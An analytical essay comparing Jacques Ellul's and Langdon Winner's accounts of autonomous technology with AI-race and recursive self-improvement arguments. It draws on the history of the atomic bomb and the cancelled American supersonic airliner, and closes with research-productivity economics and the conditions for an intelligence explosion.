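# Autonomous Technology and AI Risk: Ellul and Winner Compared with the Arguments from Competition and Instrumental Convergence

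## The atomic bomb: built because it was possible, or because of a race?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that modern technique grows by its own logic and that people no longer steer it. By "technique" he meant all methods rationally chosen for efficiency, including organization, administration and propaganda as well as machines. Writers on AI explain loss of control differently, by races between developers, by selection among competitors, and by subgoals that capable AI systems would adopt whatever their final goals.

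Ellul's reading of the atomic bomb rests on automatism, his claim that people adopt the most efficient method without any real choice. In *The Technological Society*, the English translation of his 1954 book, he likens comparing two methods to comparing two numbers, in that four is greater than three whatever anyone feels about it. Once engineers have measured what each method yields, the better one is a plain fact. Ellul calls the person who adopts it a recording device and adds that a machine could do the job. In surgery, for example, he says that once surgeons can perform a previously impossible operation, nobody chooses whether it will enter medical practice.

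Ellul himself makes the argument conditional, saying that no choice remains if someone has already stipulated the desired result. Engineers can rank the ways of separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, by cost and speed, but the ranking doesn't determine whether a government should want a bomb. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, defends Ellul against writers who expect machines to get out of control only in the future, and accepts the same limit, that work is not technical so far as a person makes a meaningful choice. Automatism is then nearly true by definition inside the technical domain, but this doesn't establish how much of life the domain includes.

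Half of Ellul's argument is about competition. A person or state facing a technically equipped opponent can keep to traditional or moral means and lose, or adopt the opponent's kind of means and win, but fall into what Ellul calls technical slavery. He writes that only a technical force can stand against another, so propaganda must be met with propaganda, and education and religion are no help. He considers this a matter of life and death for groups and individuals alike. Because the pressure comes from a rival, this half of his argument doesn't apply to a country with no efficient enemy, which could keep using inefficient means for as long as it liked. Ellul therefore already holds much of what writers on races between AI companies or selection among states offer as an alternative to his view.

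Ellul also accounts for methods that people suppress. Firms buy patents to shelve them, and he mentions a buyer who acquired working machines at England's largest glass factory in 1933 in order to destroy them. He thinks such cases show that capitalism obstructs automatism and that automatism will eventually crush capitalism. If he can count both adoption and suppression as support for his theory, ordinary examples cannot test it. The bomb is a better test, because physicists in several countries saw the same possibility within months of one another and their governments acted on it very differently.

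### What Ellul claims about the bomb

Ellul discusses the atomic bomb twice in his book. He first presents it as a typical case of simultaneous invention. By 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point, and only circumstances, such as the invasions of Norway and France and the Soviet lack of materials, gave the Americans the lead. Ellul concludes that the existing state of technique determines the next step and that almost anyone with the right training could take it. Later he argues that research had to produce the bomb before it could produce industrial power, so he thinks people who wish physicists had developed only the power are confused. In his view, a bomb is the simplest use of atomic energy, and industrial power requires engineers to solve every problem of the bomb and several more. He adds that whoever has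 the bomb in the meantime will use it, because people use every technique as soon as they have it, for good or evil. Ellul calls this the principal law of the age and sees it expressed in what the French politician Jacques Soustelle said about the bomb in May 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

The law of use is a much stronger claim than automatism. Automatism concerns only which method is chosen for a given purpose, while under the law of use, having a method is reason enough to use it. Soustelle's remark is weak evidence for this law, because by 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, and a French politician could think France needed one for that reason alone.

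Ellul's claim about simultaneous research is well supported, and he could have added Britain to his list. News of fission reached Princeton on 16 January 1939, when the Belgian theorist Leon Rosenfeld described the German experiments to a meeting of the physics department. The Princeton professor Eugene Wigner feared that Germany would build the first bomb, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. In Poland, the physicist Joseph Rotblat thought of a bomb that March, as soon as he had found that fission releases neutrons. He later began work on it in Liverpool without knowing that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were doing the same in Birmingham, he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989. But simultaneous research is also the premise of the race, because if anyone competent can take the next step, the enemy can too.

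Ellul's claim that the bomb had to come before atomic power is weaker. Industrial-scale electricity from reactors did come after the bomb, but reactors themselves came first. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the weapon, made the plutonium for its first test bomb in reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Germany meanwhile did research on reactors without a serious effort to build a weapon, which shows that a country could start towards atomic power without pursuing the bomb.

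### Why the work began

Rotblat knew for half a year that a bomb might be feasible, but it took Germany's invasion of Poland to make him work on one. He told Sherwin that he put the idea aside at first but kept thinking that German scientists might not. Over several months he worked out the justification that a bomb in Allied hands would deter Hitler from using one. In August 1939 he took his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could see nothing wrong with them but said that he himself would not work on such a thing. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat took a plan to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and his superior in Liverpool.

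Makhijani writes that fear of a German bomb was the overriding reason all the leading physicists of the Manhattan Project worked on it. The same fear set the timetable. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what his team knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists were as able as his own. The conclusion suited him because he wanted his programme to go faster. At about that time the Americans moved from research to production.

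German physicists had seen the same possibilities at about the same time, but Germany decided against a full effort to build a bomb. Its leaders concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could hardly spare, and that no other country was likely to succeed either. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* puts the decision by the end of 1942. Research continued but never grew into an industrial programme. Samuel Goudsmit, who had led the scientific search for the German bomb, testified at a Senate hearing after the war, and Time's account of the hearing adds that the Germans had thought the Allies were even further from success than Germany was.

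Ellul could call this a lack of means, the one thing he allows can halt technical progress in a country, and he would be partly right. But the Germans were also judging cost, risk and how fast others were likely to progress, and from much the same physics they reached the opposite conclusion to the Americans. If technical choice were as automatic as seeing that four is greater than three, the two countries should have agreed. The race explanation closely fits what each side believed about its rival. The Americans thought they might be behind and sped up, while the Germans thought nobody was close and did not. Such beliefs also matter in formal models of races between AI developers. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had far more industry to spare, and Germany might have lacked the resources to respond even if it had believed in an American bomb. But a bomb was physically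 possible for both countries, so that possibility cannot explain why only one of them rushed.

### After the German threat had gone

The Allies learned only gradually that Germany had no bomb. By one account, Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, reported the German decision as early as 1942, though the abstract of a physicists' conference talk, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, calls the published evidence thin. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities pointed the other way. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a group of congressmen that February that the country was probably in a race with the enemy; by June he told them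 that it had been in one. In late November, after going through captured papers and laboratories, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one in a reasonable time.

Groves wanted proof that Germany was not building a bomb. Such proof is hard to supply, so his standard allowed the race to serve as a justification for perhaps a year after it had become improbable. Caution explains some of that year, since even a late German bomb would have been a catastrophe, but it does not explain why the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

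A race with Germany cannot explain the last eight months of work before Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rotblat heard from Chadwick in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he asked to leave. The date surprised Sherwin because it precedes Goudsmit's finding. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotter relates that Leo Szilard, who had badgered the American authorities into taking the bomb seriously, spent early 1945 trying to reach President Roosevelt about post-war control. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapon, work sped up. According to the documentary film *The Day After Trinity*, the scientists there moved to a six-day week shortly after American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed.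 They tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

People who worked on the bomb sometimes describe the experience in words that Ellul could have written. Robert Wilson, a physicist, could not understand afterwards why he had not left when Germany fell. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes him as feeling that he and his colleagues had worked as "automatons". Frank Oppenheimer, another physicist, says in a film that the machinery had caught them in its trap and that nobody slowed down after the victory in Europe. His brother, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, gave the best-known version on 13 April 1954. According to WIST (2025), a collection of quotations, he said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only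 after the technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

Oppenheimer was testifying in his own defence at a security hearing, explaining why his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. He said he could not imagine that the report he and his fellow advisers wrote in late 1949 would have had the same tone if they had known what they learned by early 1951. Saying that good physics had overcome his doubts was useful to his defence. But it was also awkward to admit, because it implies that his reluctance had depended on the design looking poor, so it deserves some weight as evidence for Ellul.

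Wilson's memory is harder to use as evidence. He says that people weren't considering leaving and that he knew of nobody who suggested it. But in the same film he describes a meeting he called on the impact of "the gadget" on civilization, where thirty to fifty people discussed whether to continue. J. Robert Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding it, then came and argued that the world ought to know about atomic bombs while governments were setting up the United Nations. The people there agreed and went back to work as hard as they could, so they chose to continue after hearing the reasons. Rotblat did leave, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why. Intelligence officers had compiled a dossier on Rotblat as a Soviet spy, which their chief conceded was worthless. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. The order to keep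 quiet partly explains why Wilson remembers nobody considering leaving.

### What kept the project going

Rotblat asked his colleagues, some at the time and some much later, why they stayed on the project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving, he reports that the most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were correct, and put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some believed that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that saying so would harm their careers. Rotblat adds that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the others were content to let somebody else decide.

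Curiosity is the closest of these to automatism, and "technically sweet" describes well what aroused it. But curiosity is a motive, which one physicist can have and another lack, while Ellul's argument from arithmetic is supposed to make motives irrelevant. Curiosity also gave nobody a reason to bomb two cities once the Trinity test had answered the physicists' question.

The war with Japan did give a reason for the bomb, though the scientists came to it late. Rotblat told Makhijani that they had never had any idea of using the bomb against Japan, because nobody worried about a Japanese one. Leaders had considered it earlier. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target. There was also discussion about how to use the bomb. The physicist Ernest Lawrence, who sat on the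 scientific panel advising the government, held out for a demonstration before the panel recommended on 16 June 1945 that the bomb be used without warning. Using a new weapon on an enemy the government was still fighting was a familiar kind of political decision. The United States was not racing Japan for the bomb, since Japan was not a serious competitor. Frank Oppenheimer, however, denies that Japan was why he and his colleagues in the laboratory kept working.

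The case for sunk cost is an inference from the project's size, since Rotblat's list of reasons doesn't include the money already spent. According to the film, Robert Oppenheimer had expected a community of 30 scientists and their families, but by 1944 he was running a walled town of 6,000 people that had cost 56 million dollars, as part of what was then the most expensive scientific project in history. People who have spent on that scale usually want something to show for it.

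There is better evidence for bureaucratic momentum. Wilson recalls that in the weeks before Trinity, component after component failed when the scientists tried it out, and nothing appeared to be ready. They had postponed the test several times, but now the date of 16 July would hold "come hell or high water". This seems to fit the momentum of a large organization with a date to meet better than it fits automatism. On Ellul's account, people adopt what measurement has shown to work best, but here the schedule stood even though the measurements were coming out badly. The date may also have had a political reason, since the Potsdam conference with Stalin opened on 17 July.

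The remaining possible explanation for continuing the work is relations with the Soviet Union. The evidence is Rotblat's account of a remark by Groves at a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944. In Rotblat's essay, Groves says that subduing the Soviets was the real purpose of the bomb, but in the interview four years later the phrase is "one purpose". A "real purpose" would make the race with Germany a pretext, while "one purpose" shows only that Groves was thinking ahead. Rotblat admits that he does not have the exact words. If Groves spoke for the government, competition explains the continuation after all, with the Soviet Union replacing Germany as the rival. It would be a different sort of competition, though, because Groves was looking forward to an advantage over the Soviets and did not express the fear of finishing second that had driven the work against Germany.

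### Ellul's concession about the state

Ellul acknowledges that the state paid for atomic research. He writes that its action was certainly the deciding factor, and that the war sped the research up and directed it towards a bomb. This appears to contradict the autonomy of technique, his claim that technique develops by its own requirements, independently of politics, economics and morality. He reconciles the two by arguing that if the state had not promoted this research for the sake of war, all atomic research would have halted, peaceful and military alike. On this view, the state could support or stop atomic research as a whole, but could not choose only the parts it wanted.

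The German reactor work counts against Ellul here, since the state funded reactor research without building a bomb. Deciding whether to fund a technology also gives governments a good deal of control, and they sometimes decide against it, as the United States later did with its supersonic airliner.

One could still make the more modest claim that technique was autonomous in practice, meaning that nobody could have changed the course of the work, whatever powers they held on paper. Heystee's reading of Ellul supports this version. Ellul does not literally mean that technique exists apart from the people who practise it, so its autonomy must show in what those people can do. The claim is nearly true of a physicist at Los Alamos. Rotblat could leave, but the project went on without him, and he could not even tell his friends why he had gone. The claim is false of Groves, Stimson and the president,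 or at least nobody has shown it to be true of them. They had the authority to slow or stop the work, and they never tried to do so and failed.

Ellul would reply that people in such positions never use their authority, because a state that passes up a weapon loses to one that does not. But this is his argument from competition again, and it requires a rival. Germany was that rival until late 1944. Afterwards only the Soviet Union could have been, and the evidence that it was comes from one general's remark over dinner. Where a rival did prompt the state's decision, Ellul can concede that the state played a part and still maintain that technique was autonomous in practice. But in that case the competition between states escaped control, and technique was the means by which they competed.

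## The American supersonic airliner: a feasible technology that was dropped

The United States continued its atomic bomb project after its rival had dropped out, but Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, when both of its rivals were already flying.

Britain and France had agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144. In June 1963, just after Pan American had taken options on Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better supersonic airliner. The government would pay about three quarters of the development cost, up to $750 million, and hoped to recover the money from sales. At the end of 1966 it chose Boeing's design over Lockheed's. According to LA Weekly, 15 airlines had ordered 70 Concordes by New Year's of 1967, and 26 airlines in 14 countries had reportedly ordered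 114 of the American aircraft.

The aircraft's main problem was the sonic boom, a pressure wave that reaches the ground along its path for as long as it flies faster than sound. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out how residents would react to the booms. After more than 1,200 of them, about a quarter of the residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. In the Senate, William Proxmire of Wisconsin attacked the cost and argued that private investors would finance the aircraft if it could make a profit. Some scientists warned that the aircraft's exhaust might damage the ozone layer. President Nixon's administration, the manufacturers and the trade unions defended the project by citing jobs, exports, the danger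 of leaving the market to Concorde, and the money already spent.

On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding, and six days later the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Six members changing sides would have reversed the result in the House. The House reversed its decision in May, but the Senate again voted against funding, 58 to 37. By then the government had spent most of a billion dollars without getting a finished prototype. Sunk costs may have helped keep the bomb project going, but they did not persuade Congress to continue this one.

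Congress refused to fund the airliner, and Boeing stopped work on it although nobody had forbidden the company to continue. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ban civil aircraft from flying supersonically over American land until 1973.

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. LA Weekly notes that its makers had planned for 136 seats and ended up with 100. Most airlines with options had dropped them, and only the national airlines of Britain and France took the aircraft, 14 in all. One crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and the last commercial flight was in October 2003. The Tu-144 had carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. No airline has flown faster than sound since Concorde, but in June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the overland ban with a noise standard.

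### Two claims that the case might refute

Ellul knew that the Americans had given up the aircraft. In *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977, he repeats that anything people can do they must do, calls this the fundamental law of automatism, and says that people use every technical apparatus "without exception". A few sentences later he writes that people very rarely renounce a technical possibility, and that the American supersonic airliner was certainly such a case. He does not explain why it was dropped, and moves on to container ships and the ports that had to adapt to them. One renunciation hardly weakens a claim about what usually happens, but it contradicts "without exception".

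Earlier in the same chapter, Ellul mentions an unnamed long-range supersonic aircraft with variable geometry (wings that swing back at high speed), which the Americans abandoned after spending millions of dollars. He may well mean Boeing's airliner, which had swinging wings until 1968, when the company gave them up as too heavy. But in this earlier passage he treats the outcome as an example of automatism, in which people try several routes and the technical results determine which one is kept, without anyone making a real choice. If it is the same aircraft, he has used it both as an example of automatism and as an exception to it.

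The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. The airliner is very weak evidence against this conjecture. Development continued after 1971, and the conjecture sets no date. It also concerns capabilities rather than products, and Concorde gave passengers supersonic travel without Boeing's airliner.

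According to Bostrom, the conjecture would be false if some capability were so difficult that people never reached it however long they tried, or if people never developed something they could have developed, even though research continued. The second case would be permanent restraint, which no historian can observe. Half a century of American restraint on supersonic flight falls well short of it, particularly now that the government is undoing the ban. The conjecture is also less discouraging to a government than it sounds, because delaying a technology by fifty years does not contradict it and may be all the government wanted.

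### The defence that the aircraft was inefficient

A defender of Ellul can answer that automatism concerns the most efficient method, and by 1971 the most efficient way to cross an ocean was a large subsonic jet. Ellul writes in both books that when people abandon an excellent method, it is because they have found it less efficient from some other point of view. His example is industry dispersing its plants after concentrating them as far as possible. He also accepts in *The Technological Society* that a machine may have to be given up if it is so costly or overrefined that it threatens the technical whole. Concorde's sales suggest that this defence is right about the economics.

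But it explains the American decision and not the European one. If supersonic travel was the inefficient method, automatism should have prevented Britain and France from developing it and flying it for 27 years. If it was the efficient method, then automatism does not explain why Congress turned it down.

Ellul could reply that political motives only delay the result. He says that France and Britain chose reactors that ran on natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs, and had to admit after much testing and expense that enriched uranium was the only usable formula. Concorde's retirement would then be another delayed technical result. But Concorde was retired about forty years after Britain and France agreed to build it. If Ellul's claim allows a delay that long and sets no limit after which he would have to concede, then no aircraft in service can count as evidence against it.

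The meaning of "efficient" matters more than the delay. Ellul gives the felling of trees to clear the approaches to French highways as an example of automatism. He says that trees are more and more necessary for health, but that when they stand in the way of fast cars, people cut them down without deliberating. Efficiency here means speed, and health doesn't count. By that measure, an airliner that crossed the Atlantic in half the usual time should have been approved easily, so the vote of 1971 is a counterexample. The vote can be explained as automatic only if efficiency also includes fuel, fares and the sleep of people in Oklahoma City. Efficiency can be defined that widely, but then it should also include the health benefits of trees, and the trees might have been kept.

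Once efficiency includes whatever mattered to the people who decided, automatism becomes impossible to refute, because whichever method they choose counts as the more efficient one. We also can no longer use the theory to predict decisions, because we learn what counted as efficient only after they are made.

It can be tested if the measure and the period are fixed beforehand. A forecast in 1971 that most airlines would settle on the aircraft with the lowest cost per seat within twenty years would have been very accurate. But that forecast is about companies that have to cover their costs, and it doesn't require technique to be beyond human choice. Even the costs were partly political, because the 1973 ban kept supersonic airliners off routes across the United States, removing many of the flights that might have paid for them. Unlike the arithmetic in Ellul's comparison, Concorde's earnings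 depended a good deal on regulators' attitudes to noise.

Ellul has another defense, since he holds that every rejection of a technique brings in a new one, which people judge by efficiency alone. Recent work on supersonic flight fits this claim quite well. NASA's experimental X-59, which first flew in October 2025, has a shape meant to soften the sonic boom to a thump, so engineers are responding to a complaint about one technique by developing another. In 1971, however, Congress declined to fund the airliner and put no new technique in its place.

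### The exceptions Ellul allows

Ellul is much less absolute in the foreword he wrote in January 1964 for the American edition of *The Technological Society*. He calls his account of the future only a probability, which events may prove false, and names three things that could upset it. A general war could destroy technological society, enough people could become fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual life and resolve to assert their freedom, or God could intervene. He says he cannot rule any of these out, but a sociologist cannot take them into account either, and the first two offer no facts on which to base a projection.

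What happened in 1971 somewhat resembles the second exception, though on a small scale. Most opponents of the airliner objected to the noise and the expense, not to a threat that technique posed to the human spirit. Still, they chose to change the course of a technique, and their choice led to a recorded vote, the sort of fact that Ellul says the exception cannot supply. The exception also weakens his main claim more than he admits. If people can stop the process by deciding to, then the automatism he describes is a forecast that they won't, and the decision to stop the airliner is a case against that forecast.

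By October 1986 he had largely withdrawn the allowance. In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul (1989) writes that developments have confirmed everything he said thirty years earlier and that he has nothing to correct. He had thought for a time that new techniques, combined with a political and economic upheaval, might help bring about a freer society, but he now believes it is too late to change the course of technique. He does not mention the airliner there. A few pages later he admits one mistake, which was to underestimate technique in 1977, when he expected computers to stop becoming more powerful once they were good enough. He makes no similar correction for cases where people had refused a technique.

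### What Winner claims instead

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, starts from many of the same observations but makes a weaker claim. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) uses "technological imperative" for what a technology requires once people have chosen it. He does not mean that they must build whatever is possible. A car is useful only with fuel, repair shops and highways, and a society that has come to depend on electricity has to keep building power stations. Winner adds that such requirements turn into moral standards, so that anyone who refuses to meet them seems malicious, stupid or mad. People often cannot tell in advance everything a technology will require, so even a careful choice may commit them to things they did not foresee.

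The supersonic airliner had requirements of this kind too. For it to sell in the numbers its supporters hoped for, people under the flight paths would have had to put up with sonic booms every day. Congress considered this before anyone depended on the aircraft. Airlines had not built their timetables around it, and no passengers had moved or taken jobs on the assumption that they could cross the country in two hours. Congress could therefore refuse fairly easily. On Winner's account, refusing would have been much harder twenty years later, just as it would now be very hard for Congress to vote against jet travel itself. Unlike Ellul's law of use, Winner's version of the imperative can explain both why Congress refused and why such refusals are rare.

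Winner's other term, "technological drift", describes change that nobody steers and whose destination is uncertain. People introduce many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the technologies affect one another in ways that nobody anticipated. Drift is a problem for the usual American theory of democracy, in which people notice a threat to their interests, organize and compete with other groups. Winner points out that people often discover the threat only after the harm is done. He calls the politics that follow "barndoor closure".

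He also retells a study by Pertti Pelto of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them round up the whole herd in one operation. But the reindeer lost their tameness and had fewer calves, and many families that could not afford the machines sold their animals and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal. The herders had adopted snowmobiles to work faster and did not choose or intend these other effects.

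The airliner's opponents stopped it in time, for reasons that do not hold in every case. The sonic boom was easy to foresee, and the government had already exposed a whole city to it. The airliner also depended on an item in the federal budget, which gave opponents a single decision to fight over. The Skolts never had a chance to vote on the society that snowmobiles would give them. The case would not trouble Winner, who writes that if readers send him lists of truly voluntary changes he will gladly agree with them, and that his concern is with the important kinds of change that words like "chosen" don't fit.

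### Other technologies that people held back

A single airliner might be an exception, so its significance depends on how many similar cases there are. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that states and scientists have held back from promising technologies more often than most people think. In *No True Scotland*, writing as criticalmaas, he takes up the prior question of which cases count. People who believe in a single path of technical progress tend to dismiss an awkward case by calling the technology frivolous or an obvious dead end, by attributing its absence to local resources, or finally by saying that the society was not a real technological civilization.

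Maas considers several possible tests of a real civilization, including monuments, lasting art, resilience and a contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds none of them defensible. Some are circular. If a civilization is by definition a society that developed certain technologies, then all civilizations will have developed them. He warns that rules of evidence like these can make a theory unfalsifiable in practice. Calling every abandoned technique inefficient creates the same problem. The surviving record is also uneven. He cites the wooden towers of second-century Peshawar, which stood hundreds of feet high and burned down entirely. He proposes admitting cases generously and then weighing each one on its own terms.

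His examples there are premodern, such as Cahokia, which became a complex and dominant society without writing, and he grants that recent societies similar to our own can teach us more. The airliner is a good example by that standard, since a rich industrial country gave it up in the middle of the Cold War while its main adversary was developing one too. The case is weaker as evidence, though, because the countries that persisted lost money.

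In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, argues that people who fear advanced AI have been too quick to assume that nobody can slow it down. She lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. Nuclear power supports her argument better than the airliner would, because it plainly worked and some countries still chose to have less of it than they could have had.

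Critics object that AI promises far larger gains than most of these technologies, and certainly larger gains than the supersonic airliner did. Ellul drew a distinction that helps their case. In *The Technological Bluff* he separates five fields from all other technical progress: the atom, computing, the laser, space and genetic engineering. He says advances in heart surgery or television apply to specific domains, while these five have uses without any apparent limit. Giving up the supersonic airliner meant giving up only faster travel, but a government that gave up advanced AI would be giving up uses in medicine, administration and war, most of which it could not list beforehand.

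I find no way for Ellul's law of use to profit from this objection, however.

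## From polluted rivers to AI research done by AI: how technique adds to itself

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul claims that techniques generate further techniques, a process he calls self-augmentation. In his example, households installed waste-disposal units in their kitchen sinks to make housework easier. The units flushed so much food into the rivers that towns had to find new ways to purify the water before anyone could drink it. The bacteria that break down such waste need a lot of oxygen, so engineers then had to work out how to add oxygen to a river. If Ellul is right, Congress could cancel an airliner without much affecting the process that had produced it.

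Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation: technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically, multiplying by the same factor at each step, rather than arithmetically. Both laws concern techniques taken together. Ellul accepts that a single technique can meet a barrier, and mentions the sound barrier as one that aircraft had cleared. The loss of the American airliner therefore does not contradict the law of irreversibility. He thinks only the collapse of a whole society reverses technical progress. This makes the law hard to refute but not very informative about control, since people could give up any particular technique they disliked while the total went on growing.

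Two mechanisms underlie the law of geometric progression. Techniques create problems that only further techniques can solve, as with the polluted rivers. Techniques also combine, as methods of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government did in modern propaganda.

The river example does not support geometric growth. Each technique in the chain creates one problem and each problem requires one new technique, so the number of techniques grows arithmetically. For problems to drive geometric growth, each solution would have to create more than one new problem on average, and if it created fewer than one, the chain would eventually end. Ellul doesn't try to count how many problems each solution creates. He also assumes that a problem caused by technique has only a technical solution, although a town with a dirty river could have told households to put their scraps in the bin.

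### Counting combinations

Combination is the better argument for geometric growth, but the number of possible pairs grows only roughly with the square of the number of techniques. Each of n techniques can join n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. This growth is fast but not geometric, because each new technique raises the number of pairs by a smaller percentage than the last. An eleventh technique raises it by 22 per cent, and a twenty-first by less than 11 per cent.

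Ellul allows combinations of any size, not only pairs, and their number does grow geometrically. Ten techniques form 1,013 combinations of two or more, twenty form over a million, and each further technique roughly doubles the number. But some possible combinations are useless, such as a submarine with a waste-disposal unit for an engine. Ellul's law requires the number of useful combinations to grow geometrically. Counting the possible ones cannot show whether it does, because that depends on what share of them are useful. If a fixed share of all pairs proved useful and joined the stock of techniques, the stock would grow even faster than geometrically, but if the share fell quickly enough, growth would stop.

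The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on the same mechanism. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) describes new ideas as coming from old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into something usable. Someone has to grow the crossed plants and find out which are good. Ellul leaves this work out when he writes that discoveries arise from combination "almost without deliberate will".

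Another economist, Charles Jones, models the sorting as well. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats each combination as a random draw in which very good results are very rare. With the simplest such distribution, the best of a million recipes is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. A cook who goes from ten ingredients to twenty therefore has a thousand times as many recipes, but the best dish is only about twice as good. The number of recipes grows exponentially, while the quality of the best one grows roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients.

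### The researchers behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it takes to sustain progress. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year for chips and 5 per cent for crop yields. Research productivity was falling in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined.

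Chips improved geometrically, as Ellul's law requires, but the number of people working on them also grew geometrically, doubling about once a decade. Ellul writes that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, and takes this as a sign that technique engenders itself. But researchers are an input to technical progress, so their growing numbers are what one would expect if progress would have slowed without the added researchers. Ellul mentions the opposing view, that past progress leaves less and less room for future progress, but dismisses it by referring the reader to another economist's refutation.

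He could still reply that a slowdown within one technique proves little, because inventors keep opening up new fields. Bloom and colleagues considered this and looked at the whole American economy. They found that since the 1930s research effort had risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. This evidence is rougher than that on chips, because they inferred the flow of ideas from productivity growth, which also has other causes.

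A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that one more doubling should take more people. This is a good objection to the word "harder", because a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1970. But it doesn't help Ellul, because he claimed that growth was exponential.

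### When machines do the research

Ellul thought that technique would always need people. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if it no longer needed them. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that no single program has to rewrite its own code for this. AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres could form the loop together, provided that the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for the next. A growing share of AI in research does not by itself show that improvements are having this effect.

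Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss the confusion in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Some people use the term for any feedback from AI's capabilities to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI does all the research by itself. Ellul was describing recursive self-improvement in the loosest of these senses in 1954.

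They then avoided the term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written with seven other economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). There they ask when AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if nobody added more human researchers or computing power. They reject Good's "unquestionably" because a machine could design a better machine, but the next improvement could still be too hard for that successor to make at the same pace.

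The threshold is easiest to see if AI does all the research and a system twice as capable does it twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes twelve months. The time each later doubling takes then depends on how much more research it needs than the one before.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by the first four doublings | Progress |
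|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | slows down |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | stays steady |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | speeds up |

Progress accelerates by itself only if each doubling of capability needs less than twice the research of the one before. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the doublings speed up so quickly that even an endless series of them would take only 48 months in total. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No physical process could follow the formula to infinity, but one could follow it for long enough to matter.

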